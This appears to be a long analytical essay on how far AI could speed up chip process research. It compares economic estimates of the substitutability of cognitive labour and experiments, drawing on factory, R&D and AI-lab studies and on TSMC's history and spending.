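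AI speeds up chip research in this model mainly by making the world richer. As AI automates more work, output grows and investors can pay for more research. This is a sensible way to represent the past, when relative prices changed slowly enough that total spending was a fairly good measure of research input.

But the budget becomes a misleading measure of research input when thinking gets cheap. Suppose the imaginary lab, which spends $300 million on engineers and $200 million on lots, can suddenly buy a thousand times as much thinking for the same $300 million. Its budget is still $500 million, so the equation gives the same research input as before. A forecaster could instead value the new thinking at the old wages, which would raise the budget to about $300 billion and multiply research input by 600. That treats an hour of thinking as a perfect substitute for the wafers that the same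 money used to buy, even if the lab has already run out of wafers.

The lab's real research input would lie between these two figures, and finding it requires σ. Economists face the same problem whenever one part of a bundle becomes much cheaper, since the value of the cheaper bundle depends on how well people can switch to that part.

*GATE* includes extra costs for companies that quickly expand their computing hardware or other capital, but its research equation has no physical frictions. A shortage of fabs can therefore slow the supply of AI chips in the model without slowing the research that improves each chip. In a real fab that develops new processes on its production machines, as Intel's D2 did, shortages of production capacity and research capacity are connected.

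The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, left chip research out of its main models in 2025. Those models cover AI software research and take the growth of computing power as an input. Even if a forecast of this kind is right about the software feedback loop, it provides no evidence about how far cognitive labour can replace fab experiments.

### A thousandfold increase in every model

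The next table shows how fast chips would improve after the thousandfold increase, for two values of λ. If λ is 1, the speedup equals the research input in the second column.

| Treatment of experiments | Research input | Speedup with λ = 0.5 | Speedup with λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, with a ceiling of 100 | 29 | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Fixed 60% share, or an elasticity of one with all thinking automated | 63 | 7.9 | 1.8 |
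| Spending, with the thinking valued at today's wages | 600 | 25 | 2.4 |

The approaches differ twentyfold in research input, but with λ at 0.14, the central value in *GATE*, the highest input makes progress only about 50% faster than the lowest, because much of the added effort is wasted. If research input jumped to these levels overnight, with growth starting from today's 35% a year and β at 0.0769, then after five years chips would be 13 times better in the Full Takeoff Model's case, 16 times better with the fixed share, and 41 times better if wages set the value of thinking. Without any extra thinking, they would be five times better.

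With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, the values from Bloom and colleagues, the same 29 would improve chips about 170,000-fold in five years. It would take a little over seven years to reach the millionfold improvement that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill regard as the physical limit, and the fixed share would take a little over three. No real fab could adopt new processes that fast in either case, so the ceiling in the Full Takeoff Model would hardly be the main obstacle.

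Even with λ kept at 1, a forecaster has good reason to worry about using a single equation for the whole industry. In the earlier example, design has an α of 0.2 and a σ of 1, and process research has an α of 0.6 and a σ of 0.5. A thousandfold increase in thinking raises research input 251-fold in design but only 1.7-fold in process research. If each provides half of today's progress and their growth rates simply add, chips improve 126 times as fast. If the two hold each other back with an elasticity of 0.5, overall research input rises only 3.3-fold. These two results are much further apart than 29 and 63, and none of these models includes the elasticity between design and process research that the result depends on.

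## Estimates of the elasticity outside semiconductors

None of these forecasters measured the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and experiments. Davidson's guess about billions of uploaded minds implies a σ of about 0.79, and other models set σ to one because that makes the formula easy to work with. Economists have estimated σ from data, but for other pairs of inputs. Most studied machines and workers in factories, and a few studied researchers and their equipment or computing power.

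### How economists estimate σ

To estimate σ for chip research, an economist would record what many labs pay for engineers and test lots, and how many of each they use. The estimate of σ is the percentage by which lots per engineer rise when engineers become 1% more expensive relative to lots.

Budgets contain the same information. When engineers become 1% more expensive, the lab's spending on lots changes by (σ − 1)% relative to its spending on engineers.

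Technical change can make this method give the wrong σ. Suppose the imaginary lab has a σ of 0.5 and starts with 0.1 monthly lots per engineer. Over twenty years, engineers' pay doubles relative to the price of lots, which on its own would raise the figure to 0.14. But better software also doubles what each engineer can do, so the price of a given amount of thinking relative to lots doesn't change. The lab therefore runs as many lots per unit of thinking as before, which means twice as many per engineer. The economist sees relative pay and lots per engineer both double, and would conclude that σ is one whatever its true value.

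As Oberfield and Raval explain in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), three economists proved in 1978 that nobody can recover σ from the history of output, inputs and prices alone. To estimate it, an economist has to assume something about how technology changed or find price differences unrelated to technology.

Prices also respond to demand. If labs discover a promising transistor that needs a lot of testing, they order more lots, and fabs raise the price. Labs then use more lots just as lots become more expensive, so the estimate of σ comes out too low or even negative. The usual remedy is an *instrument*, something that changes the price without directly affecting how much labs want to buy.

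### Machines and workers in factories

Oberfield and Raval use the American census of manufacturing, which covers more than 180,000 plants every five years. Machines cost about the same everywhere, but wages differ from place to place. They compare how plants in the same industry divide their spending between machines and workers at different local wages. Where wages are 10% higher, the ratio of machine spending to labour spending is roughly 5% to 7% lower, which puts σ between 0.3 and 0.5. Nearly all the places with high wages in 1990 still had them in 2000, so the plants had plenty of time to adjust.

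A town might have high wages because its factories use unusual technology, so Oberfield and Raval also use the weather as an instrument. People accept lower pay to live somewhere with pleasant weather, and the weather has little effect on how a factory combines machines and workers. With this and other instruments, their estimates of σ stay between about 0.3 and 0.6.

Manufacturing as a whole has a higher σ than a single plant. When wages rise, plants that use many machines can undercut those that use many workers, and customers switch to them. Oberfield and Raval combine the two effects in one formula:

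σ of the industry = (1 − χ) × σ of the plant + χ × ε

Here χ measures how much plants differ in their use of machines, from 0 if all use them to the same degree to 1 if each uses only machines or only workers, and ε measures how readily spending moves between plants when their costs change. In 1987 the average plant had a σ of 0.43, χ was about 0.1 and ε was about 2.9, so the average industry had a σ of 0.68. Movement between industries raised σ for all manufacturing to 0.72. By 2007 the figure for all manufacturing had fallen to 0.54.

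AI forecasters usually quote 0.7, the estimate for manufacturing in a draft by Oberfield and Raval (2014), but the published version gives 0.5 to 0.7. Epoch AI used 0.7 in an argument about AI software, which Davidson quotes in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Epoch AI's researchers said they knew of no good estimate for AI research and offered manufacturing as an example of how strongly inputs can depend on each other.

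*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues, 2021) collected 3,186 estimates of σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, from 121 published studies. The average is 0.9, close enough to one to explain why so many economists assume that σ is exactly one. After correcting for publication bias and differences in method, the paper arrives at about 0.3, so even 0.5 to 0.7 is high by comparison.

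Gechert and colleagues show that selective publication inflates this average. A negative σ makes no sense, so a researcher who gets one looks for a mistake or tries another method. An estimate that is far too high looks less suspicious and is more likely to be published. If this happens often, the least precise estimates will also be the highest, which is what Gechert and colleagues find. When they extrapolate to an estimate with no error, they get 0.5.

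Gechert and colleagues then give more weight to studies that compare industries instead of countries and that use information on the price of capital. This gives an elasticity of 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches up to 0.6. They admit that their choice of methods is subjective, and economists disagree about which methods are best. But their estimate is within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 that Oberfield and Raval found for individual plants. If chip research had a σ of 0.3, unlimited thinking would raise research input by only about half.

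### Researchers and their equipment

Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimate σ for research itself, which makes their study the closest to the question about chips. They use American data from 1968 to 2019 and measure research output by the number of new patent applications. Their labour input is the hours worked by scientists, engineers, technicians and similar groups. Their capital input is a stock of "R&D capital" built from official investment figures, assuming that 15% of it wears out each year.

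They estimate the CES function together with the condition that labs divide their budgets sensibly. To account for technical change, they assume that researchers' productivity grew at a steady rate while the productivity of research capital rose and fell in long waves. This version fits the data much better than simpler ones and gives a σ of 0.79, with a standard error of 0.02. When they also estimate the weight on capital, σ is 0.76, with a standard error of 0.06, and the weight is 0.42, close to the 0.4 that forecasters assume for experiments in chip research.

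The small standard errors make the result look more certain than it is. The simpler versions gave values of σ from 0.74 to 2.5, so the answer depends a good deal on the assumed pattern of technical change. But σ stays below 1 when the measure of output changes. It is about 0.6 with US productivity growth in place of patents and, in the best-fitting versions, between 0.75 and 0.84 with only the most cited patents.

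A more serious problem with applying this estimate to fab experiments is how it measures capital. In the American national accounts, investment in research and development covers the whole cost of research, including salaries. The capital stock that Growiec and colleagues build is therefore closer to accumulated research spending than to physical equipment such as telescopes and test equipment. It also grew at almost the same rate as research spending, 3.4% a year compared with 3.3%. A σ of 0.7 to 0.8 may therefore partly measure how well new researchers make up for a smaller stock of past research, rather than for missing experiments.

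#### Is research capital scarce?

Growiec and colleagues conclude that research is held back by a shortage of equipment, whereas Bloom and colleagues concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. They estimate that hours of research work grew by 2.1% a year and the productivity of each hour by 1.1% a year. Research capital grew faster than hours, but its productivity fell until the early 1980s, rose as computers spread through laboratories, and stopped rising around the financial crisis of 2008. Over the whole period, the effective supply of research capital grew more slowly than that of labour. With σ below one, this means that extra researchers add less and less.

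If this is true of chips, labs already have plenty of cognitive labour, and AI would supply more of the input they need least. Governments and companies would then do better to buy test equipment.

Some evidence suggests that scarce equipment limits research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a study of the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces intense X-rays for experiments. After it opened, scientists nearby published more than scientists elsewhere in Britain. The new equipment may have raised their output, though it may also have attracted good scientists to the area.

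Growiec and colleagues' claim that ideas are no harder to find is weaker than their finding of a low σ, because it depends on how research output is measured. They count new patents, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. When Growiec and colleagues switch to productivity growth, σ stays low, but they find that an hour of research became about 2.5% less productive each year, which agrees with Bloom and colleagues.

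Chip research is also hard to explain with the scarcity theory. The research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured for semiconductors includes spending on wafers and machines, and it rose 18-fold to keep transistor counts growing at a constant rate. A shortage of equipment could explain this only if research equipment became far more expensive, or if companies kept spending on engineers when they should have been buying wafer lots. It would be strong evidence against the theory if labs that suddenly received much more test capacity hardly sped up.

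### Scientists and computing power

Like chip researchers, AI researchers have good ideas that they lack the resources to test. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson studied 136 computer-vision models, 96 that classify images and 40 that locate objects in them. For each model, they measured its improvement over earlier ones, the computing power used to train it and the skill of its team. They estimated skill with a neural network trained on 49,251 papers to predict a paper's citation count.

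This method needs no prices, because it relates output directly to inputs. A 1% increase in computing power was associated with about 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and a 1% increase in the team's skill with 0.28% to 0.30% faster progress. The estimate of σ comes from an added term that grows as a project's mix of scientists and computing becomes more lopsided. If σ were below one, lopsided projects should do worse than the Cobb–Douglas formula predicts. They didn't, and the estimates of σ cluster tightly around one.

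This result seems favourable for automated research, but it is fragile. The extra term comes from an approximation that works best when σ is near one, and it depends on what counts as a lopsided mix, and therefore on the units. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that skill has no natural unit. Unless researchers first rescale the two inputs sensibly, the estimate of σ can depend on an arbitrary choice. The study also counts only the computing power that trained each finished model and leaves out the earlier trial runs, which are the part of AI research that corresponds to test lots.

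#### Two answers from the same labs

In 2025 Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power at four AI companies. They had 27 observations, one per company per year, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They compared the computing power available for research per employee with wages relative to the price of computing, and estimated σ at 2.58.

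They then redefined an experiment as one run at near-frontier scale, because researchers who want to improve a large model may have to test their ideas on models of nearly the same size. They measured how many of these experiments a company can run by dividing its research computing by the computing used to train its largest models. With this definition they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible, but the estimate was not statistically different from zero.

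A hypothetical example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose a lab's wages stay the same while computing becomes ten times cheaper. The lab now trains models a thousand times larger, uses a thousand times as much computing for research and employs 2.6 times as many researchers.

If the input is computing, its price has fallen tenfold and each researcher uses about 385 times as much of it. Since 385 is about 10^2.6, σ is about 2.6. The lab now spends a larger share of its budget on computing, as happens when the price of a substitute falls.

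If the input is a full-size experiment, each one uses a thousand times as much computing as before at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs a hundred times as much. The lab runs as many experiments as before but has 2.6 times as many researchers, so experiments per researcher fall to 38% of their earlier level. That is a small fall for a hundredfold price rise, and it implies that σ is only about 0.2. The lab spent a larger share of its budget on experiments as they became more expensive, as happens with complements.

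Whitfill and Wu don't know which definition of the input is right. The data on computing are better, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if computing were the right input. They also repeated the calculation in several ways.

| Data or method | σ with computing as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
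| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different way of pricing computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as similar in kind, but the 0.89 is below one rather than above it, only because they priced computing differently. The estimate from 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out a σ below one either.

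The near-frontier column has a deeper problem, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use for research. Whitfill and Wu took one report about OpenAI in 2024, which put research computing at a third of training computing, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of full-size experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data. Training computing also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving only a test of whether companies with models of a given size employed fewer people when wages were high relative to the price of computing. The σ of about zero means only that they did not. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio changed much over time.

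The method also assumes that companies had the mix of people and computing they wanted. AI companies were growing so fast in these years that many probably could not hire people or get chips as quickly as they wanted.

### What this means for counting experiments in chips

Anyone who estimates σ for chip research will face the same choice of unit, most naturally between an hour of machine time and a full lot in the newest manufacturing process. A 7nm chip has nearly twice as many mask layers as a 28nm one, so a fab with the same research equipment would run about half as many full lots at 7nm as at 28nm. If E is measured in lots, it would fall by about half, as would the ceiling on what unlimited thinking could achieve, whereas E measured in machine hours would not change.

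The right unit depends on how much engineers can learn from cheap experiments. Whitfill and Wu use x for the benefit of extrapolating from small experiments to large ones. If tests on models a thousandth of the full size are as informative as full-size tests, x is 1,000. They treat x as fixed, so it doesn't affect their estimate of σ. In chips, x would be high for a question that a short loop can answer, such as whether copper fills a trench, and close to one for a question about how heat from a late step affects a transistor made weeks earlier.

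The choice of units matters less for chips than for AI, because chip experiments have grown much more slowly. Mask layers roughly doubled over several generations, while the computing power behind the largest AI models grew by many thousands of times. Estimates for chips in the two units would therefore probably be closer together than the AI estimates of 2.58 and −0.10, but they could still fall on different sides of one.

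### From factories and AI labs to chip research

Estimates of σ for factories and for research as a whole are below one, and the most direct estimates for research are 0.7 to 0.8. That range is a reasonable starting point for a single estimate for chip research, but fabs differ from these settings in several ways, some of which could raise σ and others lower it.

Growiec and colleagues cover all American research, from medicine to software. When equipment becomes scarce, research across the whole economy can move to fields that need less of it. Customers moved between factories in a similar way in Oberfield and Raval's data, which raised σ from 0.43 in the average plant to 0.72 in manufacturing as a whole. An engineer developing an etching recipe can't move to another field, so σ for process research alone is probably lower than 0.7 to 0.8. The chip industry as a whole can put more effort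 into design, but only while better designs can make up for slower improvement in transistors.

Factories are also a poor model of research. When wages rise, a factory can buy a machine that does part of a worker's job, but in chip research thinking can only help engineers choose better experiments. A factory could have a σ of 0.5 because some jobs are hard to mechanise, and we could not infer from that how many test lots a brilliant engineer could do without. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI and employment in developing countries, notes that Oberfield and Raval's range applies to traditional capital and not to AI.

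Growiec and colleagues' research capital has a related problem, since it is supposed to include researchers' computers. In an automated lab, the computers would run the AI that does the thinking, so they belong in L, but an estimate of σ between people and everything people use counts them as capital.

The largest gap is between the changes that economists have observed and the changes that AI would bring. In the data of Growiec and colleagues, research capital per hour of research grew by about 1.3% a year, so it nearly doubled in half a century. If chip labs doubled their cognitive labour and kept their experiments the same, with α at 0.4, research input would rise 1.48-fold if σ were 0.7 and 1.52-fold if σ were 1. Economists are therefore using data from a range where the two values of σ give nearly the same result. They are using it to predict what happens with a thousand times the cognitive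 labour, where the results differ by a factor of nine.

Price data help because they show how labs shift their budgets as well as how much they produce. But they allow estimates of σ only near the mix of inputs that labs have used, so they would not reveal a fall in σ once engineers had planned every lot as well as they could. They also would not reveal a rise in σ if a lab with a thousand times as much cognitive labour invented ways of working that would not have been worthwhile before.

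These estimates also come from periods when physical inputs grew faster than cognitive labour, as American researchers gained more capital per person and AI researchers gained far more computing power per person. In automated chip research, cognitive labour would grow much faster than physical inputs. The CES formula uses the same σ in both cases, but σ may differ in real labs, because having more wafers than engineers can analyse is a different situation from having more analysis than the wafers can use.

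σ also depends on how long people have to adjust. Oberfield and Raval measured how plants differ after years of high or low wages, and show that if inventors also respond to the change in prices, σ ends up between their estimate and one. This fits Charles Jones's hypothesis that σ rises towards one as people reorganise, but AI could multiply the cognitive labour in chip research before labs have time to adjust.

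Finally, all these studies measure labour in people or hours, sometimes adjusted for skill. But AI could also be faster or cleverer than any engineer a lab has employed. One exceptional engineer might save a year of testing by noticing something in the measurements that a thousand ordinary engineers would miss. If so, estimates from past hiring would understate how far AI could replace experiments.

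Because there are so many reasons to adjust the elasticity up or down, 0.7 to 0.8 is only a starting point, and anything from 0.5 to 0.95 seems defensible for chip research as a whole. With α at 0.4, the ceiling is 2.5 if the elasticity is 0.5 and tens of millions if it is 0.95. Estimates from outside semiconductors therefore support the claim that a ceiling exists much better than they support any particular height.

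### Better ways to measure it

Work from 2026 has not produced a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, partly because nobody knows whether researchers need more computing for experiments as models grow. In an October paper, Tadepalli still cites Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiments could hold back AI research, and leaves the question to later work.

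Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment instead, in which a company gives its teams random amounts of research staff and computing power and compares their progress. Random assignment would avoid the problems with prices and technical change, but it would be expensive, so they suggest two cheaper options. A company could vary the amount of AI labour without changing the human staff, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and twice both.

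The survey would be useful mainly for estimating parameters other than σ. Since doubling both inputs doubles F, the answer to the last question would give the parallelisation exponent λ. The answers to the other two would show how progress depends on each input at today's mix, and therefore give α. To estimate σ, however, managers would have to distinguish a 1.48-fold rise in research input from a 1.52-fold one, and nobody can guess that precisely. Asking about a hundred times as many researchers would separate the values of σ much better, but no manager has experience of that.

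Varying AI labour is more promising because a company can increase it a hundredfold without hiring anyone. A chipmaker could ask several teams to develop the same etching recipe, give each the same ten test lots, and let some use a hundred times as much AI labour as others. With α at 0.4 and λ at 1, the teams with more AI labour would progress 5.5 times as fast as the others if σ were 0.7 and 16 times as fast if it were 1, a difference that even a rough experiment could detect.

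## Evidence from the semiconductor industry

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and experiments in chip research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* comes closest, but it estimates σ for AI developers and finds values both above and below one. The evidence from the chip industry is indirect and comes mostly from American factory statistics and from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker.

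### Chip factories

Oberfield and Raval (2020), in *Web Appendix for Micro Data and Macro Technology*, estimate σ between machines and workers separately for each manufacturing industry. They have no figure for chipmakers alone, but chipmakers and their suppliers fall into these groups:

| Industry group | Chip companies in the group | σ across years and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical machinery, 1987–1997 | Chipmakers | 0.42–0.63 |
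| Computers and electronics, 1997–2007 | Chipmakers | 0.44–0.63 |
| Machinery, 1997–2007 | Makers of chip equipment | 0.15–0.59 |
| Chemicals, 1997–2007 | Suppliers of gases and coatings | 0.06–0.29 |

The estimates for the chipmakers' groups have standard errors of about 0.1. With an experiment weight α of 0.4, the ceiling on research input would be 2.1 if σ were 0.44 and 4.8 if σ were 0.63. Both are well below the ceiling of 8.5 for a σ of 0.7.

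But these figures are for production, where a factory can respond to higher wages by installing overhead carriers to move boxes of wafers, without changing the recipe. Research develops the recipe itself, and how easily a carrier replaces a person with a cart is no evidence of how often an engineer can skip running a test lot of wafers.

The groups are also very broad. Chipmakers share theirs with makers of phones, computers and measuring instruments, and the data stop in 2007.

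One finding in Oberfield and Raval's appendix may still carry over to research. When they let σ vary with a plant's mix of inputs, it is close to zero for the plants with the least machinery relative to labour, peaks near the middle of the range and falls slightly at the top. An automated chip lab would have a great deal of cognitive labour and few experiments, so it would most resemble the plants with the least machinery. This is only an analogy, but it supports the suspicion that a σ measured at today's mix would be too high for a lab with a thousand times as much cognitive labour.

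### Round-the-clock research at TSMC

In 2014 TSMC was trying to overtake Intel with its 10nm process. *TSMC Accelerates 10nm Process Project With Ambitious Goal* (Liu, 2014) reported that the company had put more than 400 research staff on three shifts in what it called the Night Hawk Program. They received 30% more base pay and 50% larger bonuses than their colleagues. Morris Chang, TSMC's chairman, led the team himself, and the company planned to begin general production in 2016. The Taipei Times (2015) put TSMC's research staff at 4,600, so the programme involved about 9% of them.

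TSMC's night shift looks like a natural experiment on σ, the elasticity of substitution, because the company added people and kept the same tools. A night shift helps because a research lot often has to stop until an engineer has looked at a measurement and chosen the next setting. Without a night shift, a lot that stops at seven in the evening waits until morning.

In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang, who used to run TSMC's research, recalled a dinner around 2000 at which managers from rival chipmakers asked him how TSMC could develop a generation in a year or a year and a half when they all needed two years. He told them that a generation took about six learning cycles, and that TSMC's research wafers moved three times as fast as theirs because its research engineers worked three shifts while theirs worked one. "Even if you are twice smarter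 than me, I still beat you up," he remembered saying. He admitted in the interview that "three to one" was a little exaggerated, because night shifts are not very effective.

Chiang's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much instant thinking would have sped up TSMC's cycles. The rivals' six cycles in two years took four months each, while TSMC's took two to three months. If TSMC's wafers moved three times as fast and nothing else differed, wafers spent one and a half to three months of each cycle in the rivals' fabs and two weeks to a month in TSMC's. Instant thinking would therefore have made TSMC's cycles two to six times as fast. The lower figure is more plausible, since two weeks is very short for a full pass through a fab. The range is too wide to be very useful, and it rests on one man's memory of a dinner conversation.

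#### Why the night shifts cannot fix σ

A night shift is hard to interpret because it can change both inputs. If tools had been idle at night, they now produce more experiments, so the experiment input E rises. If TSMC also hired people for the extra shifts, cognitive labour L rises too. The table shows how much research input F would increase in each case, with α at 0.4.

| Change | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 |
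|---|---|---|---|
| Three times the staff, same tool time | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Same staff, three times the tool time | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Three times both | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Going by the times quoted at the dinner, TSMC was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as its rivals. This speedup is consistent with every entry in the first two rows, and with the last row if the parallelisation exponent λ is between about 0.26 and 0.63. So we couldn't infer σ from a speedup of this size, even if we knew exactly which inputs had changed.

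Chiang's boast has the same problem. Suppose a rival has twice TSMC's cognitive labour, while TSMC has three times the rival's tool time. With σ at 0.5, the rival's research input is 1.43 and TSMC's is 1.36. With σ at 1, they are 1.52 and 1.55. The two companies are nearly level at both values.

For the 10nm programme, even the research inputs are uncertain. If TSMC's research had run around the clock since about 2000, as Chiang remembers, Night Hawk may mostly have added people to tools that were already busy. TSMC doesn't seem to have published a figure for the time Night Hawk saved. Chang told shareholders that he was "quite satisfied" with progress, but he was assessing his own project as chairman. Chiang warned colleagues against celebrating if TSMC released a 10nm process before Intel, because TSMC's was closer in dimensions to Intel's 14nm process. He also credits TSMC's eventual lead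 largely to Intel's mistakes.

The pay is better evidence of which input was scarce. TSMC could have hired more day-shift engineers at normal rates, but it paid a premium of 30% to 50% for people willing to work at night. It must have expected a night engineer to be worth at least that much more than an extra day engineer, and the obvious difference is that wafers would otherwise have waited overnight. The programme was also cheap. *TSMC Boosts Pay by 44.5% to Win the Global Semiconductor Talent War*, a techovedas blog post, puts average pay at TSMC at $116,800 in 2024. If all 400 engineers had earned 50% more than that ten years earlier, they would have cost $70 million, under 4% of the $1.9 billion that TSMC spent on research in 2014.

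So fab time was probably the scarce input, but TSMC got more of it by adding people. An AI could choose the next setting at night without a pay premium, which might be a large gain for a lab that still works one shift. But running 24 hours a day would at most triple that lab's tool time, and the leading company may already have had most of that gain. Chiang also describes calling in equipment engineers at night to repair machines, which software alone could not do.

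### A decade of TSMC's research spending

TSMC is a good company for studying process research because it designs no chips of its own. Its parent-company accounts, which exclude subsidiaries, allow a comparison of 2014 and 2015 with 2024 and 2025.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending (NT$ billion) | 55.8 | 64.8 | 198.4 | 237.0 |
| Share of revenue | 7.4% | 7.7% | 6.9% | 6.3% |

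TSMC's research spending rose 3.7-fold from 2015 to 2025, or about 14% a year, while its revenue rose 4.5-fold. Including subsidiaries, TSMC spent NT$246 billion on research in 2025 and nearly NT$43 billion in the first two months of 2026.

TSMC's 2014 research spending was NT$12.1 million for each of its 4,600 research staff. The techovedas figures imply that average pay at TSMC was about NT$2.5 million in 2020, and it was probably lower in 2014. Salaries would then make up roughly a fifth of research spending, and experiments and other costs the rest. That would make α about 0.8, far higher than the 0.16 to 0.36 in the American accounts, which mix process research with design.

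This estimate is rough. Researchers may earn more than the average employee, the 4,600 figure may leave out technicians, and some of the other spending went on things like software and outside services. If the true cost of cognitive labour was twice as high, α would be about 0.6. Even a rough figure is informative, though, because the ceiling depends strongly on α. With σ at 0.7, an α of 0.8 gives a ceiling of only 1.7, and an α of 0.6 gives 3.3. For a company like TSMC, the usual assumption of 0.4 may be too low, which would overstate how much AI could speed up research.

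#### Bounding σ with spending and prices

Company accounts could also provide evidence about σ, because engineers' share of the budget rises with their relative price only if σ is below one. The sizes of the two changes would give an estimate of σ.

This example applies the idea to TSMC from 2014 to 2024, using real spending totals and the real figure of 4,600 staff. The other inputs are assumptions: average researcher pay doubled from NT$1.8 million to NT$3.6 million, all other research spending went on experiments, and the number of researchers grew to either 6,900 or 9,200.

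With 9,200 researchers, spending on experiments falls from 5.7 times the wage bill to 5.0 times. If an experiment cost the same in 2024 as in 2014, engineers had become twice as expensive relative to experiments, and

σ − 1 = ln(5.0/5.7) / ln(2) ≈ −0.2

so σ is about 0.8. With 6,900 researchers, the ratio rises to 7.0 and σ comes out at about 1.3. The next table repeats the calculation for other prices.

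| Price of an experiment, 2014 to 2024 | σ with 6,900 researchers | σ with 9,200 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Up 50% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Quadrupled | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The conclusion about σ depends on the assumed price of experiments. If that price quadrupled, it rose faster than wages, and the same budgets imply the opposite conclusion. A quadrupling is quite possible if an experiment means a full lot in the newest process, because new processes need more steps and much more expensive machines. But the price of an hour on an older etching machine may hardly have changed.

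Wages are easier to observe, but they can also be misleading. The Taipei Times (2020) reported that TSMC would raise regular pay by an average of 20%, the largest rise in its history. The previous big rise, of 15% in 2009, came just before the company scrapped its stock bonuses. A wage series built from announcements of regular pay would count the 2009 rise in full, even though it partly replaced those bonuses.

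Better software would distort the estimate too, and a single company's accounts can't be used to compare places, as Oberfield and Raval did to avoid this problem. TSMC's accounts therefore add little to what we could have guessed about σ, since they only place it somewhere between 0.5 and 1.7.

### Testimony about what limits process development

TSMC's descriptions of its development work have barely changed in ten years. In 2015, its 10nm development focused on setting up a baseline manufacturing process, settling the design rules and "yield learning", which means raising the percentage of chips that work, according to TSMC's *Technology Leadership*. In 2025, TSMC listed baseline setup, yield learning, and the performance of transistors and wiring as the main activities for A14, the generation after its 2nm family. All of these activities require running wafers, finding out what went wrong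 and running more. But a list of activities in an annual report doesn't show whether the company was short of wafers or of people who could interpret the results.

Chiang's recollections are more specific, and they offer evidence for both sides. Around the late 1990s, TSMC tried a new insulator between the wires of its 0.18-micron chips. Engineers spread it on the wafer as a liquid and baked it, which was cheaper than depositing a film from gas and left a flatter surface. The insulator passed every reliability test in research, but the chips developed reliability problems once TSMC began making them in large volumes. The engineers worked through Christmas and Chinese New Year to go back to the old material. TSMC later learned that Texas Instruments had gone through the same thing.

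Chiang thinks the material shrank differently from the old one and put stress on the chip, but adds, "I really cannot explain beyond that point." Only a large number of wafers revealed the problem, which two teams of good engineers had failed to predict. A better theory of how such films shrink might have revealed it earlier, so the case doesn't prove that the problem was unpredictable.

The expensive failure helped TSMC overtake a more experienced competitor two generations later. IBM and its partners paired their new copper wires with another spread-on low-k insulator, which turned out to be unreliable, while Chiang refused to use the technique again. IBM had worked on copper for more than ten years and TSMC had no experience with it, yet TSMC became the first company to ship wafers that combined copper with a low-k insulator.

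Another of Chiang's stories suggests that know-how can be the scarce input. WaferTech, TSMC's factory in the United States, was performing far worse than the company's factories in Taiwan until TSMC sent 20 people, including a new fab manager and specialists from each department, who fixed it. Chiang gives no figures, and this was a production problem whose solution already existed in Taiwan. Still, it shows that the same kind of equipment can achieve much more with the right people, as we would expect if thinking substitutes well for machines up to the level of the best existing practice.

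The strongest recent statement of the opposite view is an online post, *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, which argues that even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers to see how defects appear. It hypothesizes that human-level AI with robot bodies would raise the growth rate of chip manufacturing by only 20% to 30% over the next two to three years. This is an opinion about factory output, so it can't be turned into a value of σ for research. Even if the post is right about defects, neither it nor Chiang estimates how many wafers a perfect analyst would need, which is the number that matters.

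### The data that would settle the question

A chipmaker could estimate σ from its own records if it kept them by project. The projects should be small, such as an etching recipe or one layer of wiring, because even a large company develops only a few complete processes in a decade.

| Record for each project | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Lots started, with the number of wafers and the steps each went through | Separates short loops from full lots |
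| Hours on each type of tool | Measures E in a unit that doesn't change with each generation |
| Hours worked by engineers and technicians, and the computing used by AI | Separates thinking from physical work |
| Wages and the internal price of tool time | Gives α and the relative price |
| Dates when each lot started, finished and led to a new lot | Shows how much of the delay is thinking |
| Results, such as defects per wafer or transistor speed, at regular intervals | Measures progress |

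With data on both wafer lots and tool hours, the company could also check which unit predicts progress better. This would help it choose between them, which matters because different units gave opposite answers for AI companies.

Company records alone wouldn't be enough, because managers give more people and more wafers to projects they consider promising. The company would need changes in staffing or wafer supply that had nothing to do with a project's prospects. For example, a three-week machine breakdown or a late delivery from a toolmaker can cut one team's experiments but not another's. These accidents could give a decent estimate of how much progress depends on experiments at today's mix of cognitive labour and experiments. They would help little in estimating the elasticity of substitution, σ, because they rarely change that mix by more than a factor of two or three.

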